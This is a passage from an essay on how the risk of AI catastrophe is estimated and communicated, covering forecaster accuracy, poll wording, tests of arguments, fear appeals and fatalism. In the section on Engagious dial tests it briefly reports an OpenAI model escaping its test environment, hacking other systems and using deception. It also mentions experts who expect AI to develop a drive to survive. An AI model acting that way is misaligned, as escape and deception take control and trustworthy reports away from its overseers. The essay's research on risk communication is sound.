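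The larger differences were about how the world works and how fast it changes. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the arrival of humans, which wiped out large mammals on most continents. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups were much closer on the probability of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which worried participants put at 40% and sceptics at 30%. Much of the disagreement about the risk within ten years may therefore be about timing.

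By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the example of an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. In more recent scoring, Todd (2026) found a similar pattern in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

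This weakens the 0.38% estimate to the extent that it assumed slow progress. It doesn't show that the 3% is right, because an AI that can win medals won't necessarily kill people. Specialists also overestimated change in other areas. They forecast that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-run risks.

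Superforecasters and experts agree more closely about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance.

Experts also differ in what they imagine when they hear "AI". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters. Experts in one see future AI as a tool that people can switch off, while those in the other see it as an agent that will develop its own drive to survive. The least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety research ideas. Unfamiliarity may make them less worried, or they may not read the research because they aren't worried. Of all the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned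 about catastrophic risks, a milder statement than any numerical estimate of the odds and one that both clusters can accept.

Chatbots may hide how uncertain the odds are. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models largely echo what people have written, including published surveys, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist.

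### One survey, several headlines

The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave estimates from 0% to 100%. A journalist could summarise the estimates in any of these ways.

| Summary | Figure | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 5% | Typical AI researcher sees a 1 in 20 risk |
| Mean (the average answer) | 16.2% | AI researchers put the risk at 16% on average |
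| Range of the middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | AI researchers can't agree |

The mean is so much higher than the median because a few very high answers pull the mean up. Low answers can't pull it down as far, because nobody can answer less than zero. Suppose five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, as in the survey. If the highest answer were 30% instead, the mean would fall to 9.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

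The choice matters even more when an estimate has several steps. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who gave probabilities for six events that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%. After accounting for how widely the answers varied, the essay gives a best estimate of 1.6% and says the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

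A chain of two steps shows how this happens. Suppose each step's probability is either 1% or 99%, and we think the two are equally likely. The average for each step is 50%, and the average for the chain is 25%. But the chain has a high probability only if both steps do, which happens in one case out of four. In the other three cases, the risk is about 1% or less.

"The risk is 25%" and "the risk is probably 1% or less" are then both fair descriptions of the same beliefs. The 25% is the right number for someone deciding whether to pull the trigger once, just as 10% was right for the table where nine guns out of ten were empty. The smaller number better describes what an investigation would probably find. The essay doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible, and its author would think very hard before accepting that chance of dying in a bone marrow operation to save a stranger.

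Averaging over different people is less well founded than averaging over one's own uncertainty, because it gives every respondent the same weight. The choice of respondents can also affect the result more than the choice of statistic. At a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median answer before anyone spoke was in the 40–60% bracket. The organisers had altered the question slightly, but people who attend an event on AI extinction are also hardly typical.

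Some estimates of AI risk appear to conflict because they define catastrophe differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The panel's definition requires the death of a tenth of humanity, while the 24 areas include discrimination and fraud.

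### How people read a range

A speaker who doubts a single number can give a range, such as "somewhere between 1% and 30%". People then have to guess which values in the range are likely. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which these guesses varied widely. More numerate people tended to imagine something like a bell curve, with the middle values most likely. Adding a best estimate made that interpretation more common, and simple graphics made people's interpretations more alike.

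The bell curve can mislead people about AI risk. Someone who says "between 0.1% and 10%" may be thinking in factors of ten, with 1% in the middle, but a listener who looks for the midpoint will get about 5%. The speaker can prevent this misunderstanding by also giving a best estimate.

Vague ranges also allow wishful thinking. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people's motives affected which values they took to be likely. Given a range of 1% to 30%, a listener who works for an AI company may remember the 1%, while one who already fears AI may remember the 30%.

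The ends of a range aren't neutral either. *The taming of uncertainty* (2019), a talk on how people express uncertain quantities, argues that ranges also suggest what to think and decide. "Up to 30%" and "at least 1%" can come from the same range, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like a reassurance.

### Trust and concern

Giving a numerical range had only a minor effect on trust in a 2020 study by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, though speakers often fear that admitting doubt will make people distrust them. Admitting uncertainty in words lowered trust somewhat more. The study consisted of four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website, using short news texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration. People's prior beliefs about a subject affected how far they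 trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it made no difference to trust in the source.

These results are encouraging, but they concern statistics that somebody had counted or measured. An estimate of AI risk can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and people may see "between 0.1% and 10%" as no information at all. The doubt about AI also comes partly from experts contradicting one another, and hearing that is different from hearing one office admit a margin of error. The loss of trust could well be larger for AI.

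The experiments measured trust, so they are weak evidence about concern. Ambiguity aversion suggests that unknown odds should worry people more, at least when a speaker draws attention to them. Fox-Glassman and Weber's study suggests the reverse, since people there judged unfamiliar and poorly understood hazards to be less deadly, other things being equal. If listeners interpret vague ranges to fit their existing views, those ranges would push worried and unworried listeners further apart. The safest summary is that admitting uncertainty with a number slightly reduces trust and could either raise or lower concern about AI.

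### The argument about false precision

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, argues that a good forecast needs a precise event, a deadline and someone to check it afterwards, and that nobody can check a forecast of everyone's death. People also make forecasts for small talk, attention and reputation, and Harford suspects that many p(doom) forecasts are of this kind. Shendruk, like Gold, objects that the 10% sounds scientific and so lends authority to a wild claim.

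Harford's best point is that even a correct number may not help. Planners at a large computer company once forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether that power would come from the mainframes they sold or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a listener told only that the risk is 10% doesn't learn how the disaster would happen or what would prevent it.

The usual reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't get rid of the judgement. Suppose an executive says that the odds are unknowable and carries on building. Let *G* be what the world gains if all goes well, *L* what it loses if everyone dies, and *p* the probability of that. By the same arithmetic as for the plane, and leaving aside what rivals do, building is worth it on average only if

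*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *L* is 99 times *G*, the executive is acting as if *p* were below 1%. Saying so would at least let other people disagree. The executive could answer that averages are the wrong way to decide about a risk like this one, but should then give the public another rule.

The reply is sound, I would say, for decisions, and it doesn't require much precision. 

One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' project thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy, because both were far too high. Someone who agrees only needs to know that the risk is above some threshold. Gowers's argument for cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points doesn't depend on a precise estimate either.

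False precision is a fault, but a rounded 10% is a mild case of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of AI-generated forecasts gives the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 12.3%. The decimal place makes this look like a measurement, but it is the median of four language models' forecasts. Even for 2050, the models' answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### Wording for the running example

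A speaker who holds the 10% estimate could say:

"My best guess is that there's about a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years. Nobody can measure that, and I wouldn't be shocked if the right number were 2% or 30%."

A journalist reporting someone else's estimate has to include the disagreement:

"One Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Others who have studied the question put it well below 1%, and months of debate have changed few minds."

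And for an audience that has already heard the comparison with Russian roulette:

"It's like a revolver nobody has managed to open. I think about one chamber in ten is loaded, and other people think it's one in several hundred. We could try to find out before anyone pulls the trigger."

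## Predicting the effect on support for AI policy

A campaigner who compares AI to a plane with a 10% chance of crashing usually hopes that listeners will back a law. For that to happen, the comparison has to raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, or at least make that chance mean something to them. They then have to worry more, that worry has to lead them to support a policy, and their support has to lead to action, such as voting differently or writing to a senator.

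A campaign loses people at each step between hearing a comparison and acting on it. Suppose a comparison raises the risk estimates of 20 listeners in 100. If half of those 20 become more worried, half of the more worried begin to support a law they had not supported, and one in ten of the new supporters writes to a politician, the comparison produces one letter for every 200 listeners.

These shares are only an illustration, and the real ones are unknown. Researchers have tested whether messages about AI change people's estimates and worries. The evidence that worry leads to support comes mainly from polls, which can show that two opinions go together but not that one causes the other. The evidence that support leads to action is little more than people's own statements about what would move them to act. People can also support rules on AI for reasons unrelated to extinction.

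### What the autumn polls asked

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon's resignation. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% presumably had no opinion.

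An editor can get very different headlines out of these answers.

| Summary | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction by AI is almost certain | "Almost certain" | 17% |
| The risk is at least significant | The above and "significant" | 37% |
| The risk is at least moderate | The above and "moderate" | 63% |
| The risk is at most moderate | "Moderate", very small or none | 48% |

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the largest figure, and Landymore's title goes further. But the people who called the risk moderate count toward both that 63% and the 48% who think it is moderate at most. Someone can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it. "Moderate" is a verbal probability, so one person may mean 5% by it and another 40%.

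Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, measured concern rather than perceived probability. It found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The combined 73% is a large share, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned about a potential threat to survival.

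"Concerned" is also ambiguous. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) noted that people answering an earlier YouGov question might have been reporting how probable they thought the end of humanity was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. When Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 how much they worried about AI in daily life, 72% said a little or not at all, while 46% in the YouGov poll had been very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

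Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed. This result is more convincing than one from a question about safety alone because respondents were told about the possible slowdown. In the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% chose the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

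Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternatives offered. When Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing for the sake of its benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% chose to slow down. Many of the people who chose Politico's pause would probably have chosen slowing down if they could. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concludes that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A campaigner could therefore accurately quote 30% support for stopping, 48% for a pause, or 77% for stopping or slowing.

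An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), also found that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June, before the warnings went viral, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute has a stake in that result, but Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found equally lopsided support for safety standards. A comparison with Russian roulette can win over few more people to a rule that nearly nine in ten already support.

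### Changes since 2023

Polls can be reliably compared over time only when the pollster repeats the same question, as YouGov did on concern that AI could end humanity. YouGov reports in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Party loyalty may explain part of this difference, since President Trump has played down such fears.

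Quinnipiac has also asked repeatedly whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share of Americans expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. (Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) calls this an 11% increase, but it is 11 percentage points, or 25%.) At the end of September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, the share was 53%. The warnings therefore had no visible effect on this opinion, though a question about daily life may not be a good way to detect one.

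The deadline matters as much in polls as in expert estimates. In spring 2023, YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit, and 44% answered "very" or "somewhat" likely. The same month, Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods, and 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, compared with 22% within fifty. The two pollsters used different samples and answer options, but the 9% and 22% come from the same sample and scale. Politico's question also seems to have had no deadline, so its 63% doesn't measure how many Americans agree with Hubinger, whose estimate covers ten years.

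### From a likely extinction to a political priority

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely and did not list AI.

These figures allow a rough test of whether voters who think extinction likely are also more likely to prioritize AI. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without listing AI, about 2% did both, which is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73, or 5.5%, listed AI. Voters who thought extinction likely seem to have been barely more likely to treat AI as a leading issue. Rounding could shift both figures by a point or two, and voters could list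 only two issues, but a strong link would still have shown up.

The link with support for a policy is firmer. In the Rethink Priorities poll, people who expected AI to cause extinction within fifty years were more likely to support a pause on some AI research. They were also more likely to support a federal regulator, but this link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Expecting more harm than good from AI predicted support for both policies more consistently. These results don't establish that fear of extinction makes people want a pause, since a general dislike of technology companies could lead people to give both answers.

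In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Its follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, the most common explanation, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that AI was not a threat yet.

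Many objected to the comparison itself because they thought AI was less dangerous. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Rethink Priorities notes that some of them might still support action on AI, because people can reject the comparison and accept that there is a risk. The statement contains no probability, so these objections are only indirect evidence about analogies involving planes and revolvers. But they suggest that comparing AI to a familiar disaster gives doubtful listeners something easy to disagree with.

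### Tests of arguments

AI Impacts tried to measure the first link directly in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and repeated the question. One argument was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. About 570 people took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one.

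In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. Excluding the control, estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average, from a starting mean of 24% (the starting median was 11%). The argument about music ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top in how compelling people rated it. People's ratings of an argument are therefore a poor guide to whether it has changed their minds, so asking audiences whether they liked a comparison is a poor way to test it.

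The argument from expert opinion did worst. Participants read that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. A reader of the post suggested anchoring as the cause. Half the participants had started at 11% or more, so a quoted 5% would tend to lower their estimates. If that is right, Hubinger's 10% could lower many listeners' estimates, although he meant it as a warning. A comparison with a plane could still increase their concern, because they might learn from it that 10% is high.

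In an early round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall.

AI Impacts calls its own poll small and scrappy. Each argument had only about 45 readers in the main round, so the ranking of the arguments is uncertain. The answer format also affected the estimates, which were lower when people chose from buttons, including one for "less than 1%", than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

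The Harvard event tested a much longer message. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk, then a moderator put objections to him for about 35 minutes and the audience asked questions. The audience's median estimate was in the 40–60% bracket before the event and the 60–80% bracket afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives this as a rise from 50% to 70%, the midpoints of the two brackets. This makes the change look larger than it was, because the median can only jump from one midpoint to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

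The event affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93% before the event and rose to 96%, so there was almost no room to observe an effect on policy opinions.

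Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who wrote up the results. There was no control group, and listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him. The 89 people whose answers could be matched were about half of an audience that had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 40 others answered only before the talk. The question was also conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unhindered. Even so, an hour of argument moved the average by six points, and a few lines of text, which is longer than the usual one-sentence gamble comparison, moved it by about one.

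### Tests of campaign messages

The Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI, tested what makes people act, together with an advertising agency and a think tank. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

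Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages drawn at random, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message picked equally often as most and least likely scored zero. Of the six topics, jobs scored highest, children also scored well and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds and last or next to last in most other groups.

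The method ranks messages against each other, so some theme must come last even if all six would persuade people to act. It does not measure whether any message changes a belief, wins support for a law or gets a petition signed. People who already support safety standards may find a message about jobs more compelling without changing their opinion of the standards. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. One badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the whole score for mental health.

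Trippenbach and colleagues, who wanted to move campaigns away from extinction, attribute the result to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and ignoring dangers they have not experienced. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Their argument that warnings of extinction had failed to hold the public's attention is also weaker now, because Coxon's warning went viral less than a year later.

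In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial groups with liberal and conservative men and women in separate groups. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), Engagious reports that participants backed six specific measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The measures included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives liked the six measures much better than the general idea of "more regulation."

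In the first round, the script told people to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The result fits Quinnipiac's finding that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Politico's finding that 26% see such warnings as marketing. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and a catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

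Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. Because there was no control group, and the summary doesn't name a sponsor or give group sizes, the contrast between executives and an incident is suggestive at best. It agrees with the AI Impacts result, in which expert opinion also did badly. It also points to a weakness of every gamble comparison. A plane or a revolver can show how large 10% is, but it doesn't show a listener who doubts that AI could kill anyone how that might happen.

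Some conservative men in the groups worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. The plane comparison does not answer this objection about rivals.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that headlines about AI catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which was much greater to begin with. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The experiments tested some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and false information.

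These are large randomised experiments, so they are better evidence than anything in the campaign tests. But they can't show whether warnings of extinction push other AI problems off the agendas of parliaments and newspapers, which is one version of the criticism. Hoes and Gilardi measured readers' worries, and a person can easily worry about two things at once, while a parliament has limited time and a newspaper has limited space on its front page.

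When pollsters force a choice between AI risks, people tend to choose present and human dangers. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, against 33% for autonomous AI agents. Existential risk came last when Trippenbach and colleagues forced a choice. The worry that extinction will crowd out other concerns about AI therefore seems unfounded for the general public, and a campaigner who raises extinction has more reason to fear being ignored than to fear displacing those concerns.

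### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to see either a gamble comparison for AI risk or the plain number, and then measured their support for a policy. The closest is probably Coleman and colleagues' experiment with the city of a million, which changed people's thresholds but not their priorities. It concerned extinction from any cause and used a city as its comparison rather than a gamble.

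Trials on other risks allow a rough prediction. In the 1-in-X experiments, changing how a probability was written multiplied the odds of a cautious decision by 1.32. In the asbestos trial, the list of everyday risks had a stronger effect in the reassuring direction, dividing the odds of a guilty verdict by about 2.7. If a comparison multiplies the odds of supporting a policy by *k*, support rises from *p* to

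*kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

The table applies both values of *k* to the autumn polls, on the assumption that an alarming comparison could have as strong an effect as the reassuring list did.

| Policy | Support in September 2026 | Weak effect (*k* = 1.32) | Strong effect (*k* = 2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| A pause, against carrying on | 48% | 55% | 71% |
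| Stopping until safety can be evaluated | 30% | 36% | 54% |

A comparison could hardly change support for safety standards, but if its effect is strong, it would turn minority support for stopping into a majority. A strong effect is probably too generous an assumption for a public debate. An expert's criticism cancelled the effect of the asbestos list, and estimates also fell alongside counterarguments in the AI Impacts test. Anyone who hears AI compared to a faulty plane will sooner or later hear a reply from LeCun or someone like him, so the weak-effect column seems the better guess.

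## Avoiding fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is settled whatever anyone does. A listener can accept that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten and support a law to reduce it, yet do nothing because they think it is too late. Campaigners have an obvious reason not to spread fatalism, and so do speakers who only want to inform, because an estimate of 10% doesn't imply that nobody can change the odds.

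### Worry, pessimism and calm inaction

Worry is a feeling, and a worried person may work hard to prevent what they fear. Pessimism means expecting things to go badly. Fatalism means believing that nothing anyone does will change the outcome, so a fatalist can be sure that AI will turn out well. MIRI's research leaders are pessimists but not fatalists, since they think governments could prevent extinction. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, likewise treats the probability of human extinction and its inevitability as separate questions, and thinks the answers people take for granted shape the mood of their times.

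Many people who do nothing about a risk are neither worried nor fatalistic. They think the chance is small, assume that somebody else will deal with it, or care more about other problems. Caring more about other problems was the most common reason people gave Rethink Priorities for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement. A speaker who mistakes these people for fatalists will offer them hope instead of the evidence they wanted.

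SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that belief in the danger rose after the September warnings but behaviour did not change. Its "most exact measure" of this gap is a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which PauseAI called the largest protest ever organised around AI safety. But the march took place on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon's post, so its size cannot show how people reacted to the post. Even a small march in October would not have shown fatalism, because people who are calm about the danger also stay home.

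### Fear without a remedy

The best-known theory of how frightened people come to ignore a danger is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they judge efficacy, which covers both whether an action would work against the threat (response efficacy) and whether they are able to take that action (self-efficacy).

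People who believe they can act effectively against a threat try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, while others try to control their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoiding the subject, playing down the threat and rejecting the message as common ways of controlling fear. Resignation could serve the same purpose, because someone who has decided that nothing will help can stop looking for a solution. If the theory is right, comparing AI to Russian roulette without mentioning a remedy is likely to make people manage their fear instead of the danger.

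Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this theory and several others by pooling experiments on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. The experiments came from 127 articles and included 248 samples and 27,372 participants. On average, people who saw a frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to what it recommended than people who saw a milder message or none. A random person from the first group would be closer than a random person from the second about 58% of the time.

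Efficacy mattered, though less than the theory predicts. The average effect was 0.43 when the message told people that they could act or that acting would help, and 0.21 when it did not, so frightening messages still worked without such a statement. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, recommendation or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average.

Single studies sometimes seem to fit Witte's prediction better. In an experiment on HIV, some people read that condoms can prevent infection, and others read that infection is possible even with a condom. A more frightening message raised intentions by 0.76 standard deviations in the first group and lowered them by 0.19 in the second. But each comparison involved only 30 people, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

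Three other results bear on AI comparisons:

- Very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones. Since extinction is already frightening, adding a revolver may gain a campaigner nothing. Only 21 samples allowed this comparison, however.
- Requests for a single action, such as one vaccination, had an effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for repeated actions such as regular exercise.
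- Mentioning death made no reliable difference. This weakens one of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations for the low ranking of extinction messages, that people avoid reminders of death.

Health campaigns and warnings about AI ask people to do different things. A tetanus shot protects the person who gets it, while a letter to a senator protects people only if many others also write and the law passes and works. Anyone can write a letter, so self-efficacy is high, but response efficacy, the belief that the action will work, may be very low.

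Telling people that an action works seems to matter more than telling them that they can take it. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) pooled 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they stated that the recommended action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Stating that people were able to take the action made almost no difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). The two effects are hard to separate precisely, because only one experiment varied the two kinds of statement independently. But the results suggest that explaining how petitions have changed laws is much more useful than saying "you can easily sign this petition".

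Four-fifths of the messages concerned health. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.06 for the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, the topics closest to AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar group of studies, perhaps partly because they also counted changes in attitude. A frightening message about AI will probably change behaviour very little, whether or not it causes fatalism.

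Critics of fear appeals also note that little of the evidence measures behaviour. Of the 54 articles in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, only one did, and it found that a frightening flipchart did not increase tetanus vaccinations. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* argues that fear appeals change behaviour only in rare circumstances, when people feel both threatened and able to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the positive average effect of fear appeals without efficacy statements, although most of the studies behind that average measured what people thought or intended shortly after reading a message.

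### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath. About 100 million people watched (Overpeck, 2012, *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*). The broadcast is probably the best historical parallel to an extinction warning that reaches most of a country at once.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. They describe the reactions as depressive. People felt more passive about nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet more of them intended to act against nuclear war than before, especially those who had watched the film.

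Efficacy fell while intentions rose, which we would not expect from Witte's theory. Perhaps efficacy stayed high enough for people to act, or perhaps some people meant to protest because it seemed right, even if it might not work. Intending to protest also takes no effort. Many of the changes appeared in people who had not seen the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the public controversy around it. Other news in that tense month could also have contributed.

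Frightened viewers in 1983 also had a movement to join. In The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on*, the historian Luc-André Brunet describes mass protests against nuclear weapons as tensions grew after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. People frightened by Coxon's post in 2026 had far fewer organisations to turn to, and that difference may matter more than the wording of any warning.

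The film's most important viewer was President Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before it aired. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the film and its aftermath with making the world safer for a time. The diary doesn't show that the film caused Reagan's later change of policy. It does show that a depressed viewer need not be passive, though Reagan had more power over nuclear weapons than almost anyone else.

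### Gloomy messages about the climate

The largest experiment on gloomy messages is about climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One message described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a fact about climate on social media. Finally, they offered participants a task that took effort: searching up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a tree for every page completed.

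The gloomy message increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other message, but people who read it planted fewer trees. Sharing takes a second, whereas planting trees in the study meant searching pages of numbers, which is dull work. The increase in sharing fits what happened in September, when Coxon's warning went viral. The gloomy message also reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. That should concern AI campaigners, because belief in climate change averaged 86 out of 100 in this study, and many more people doubt that AI will destroy humanity than doubt climate change.

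The drop in tree planting may not be due to despair. Writing a letter to be read by a child in the future also reduced tree planting, as did an appeal to work together, and neither is gloomy. The exercises that lowered effort also took the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. Some of the drops remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, and they also suggest that making the consequences vivid may have made planting a tree feel futile. We can't tell from their data how much of the effect came from tiredness and how much from helplessness.

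### Whether people think AI's course can change

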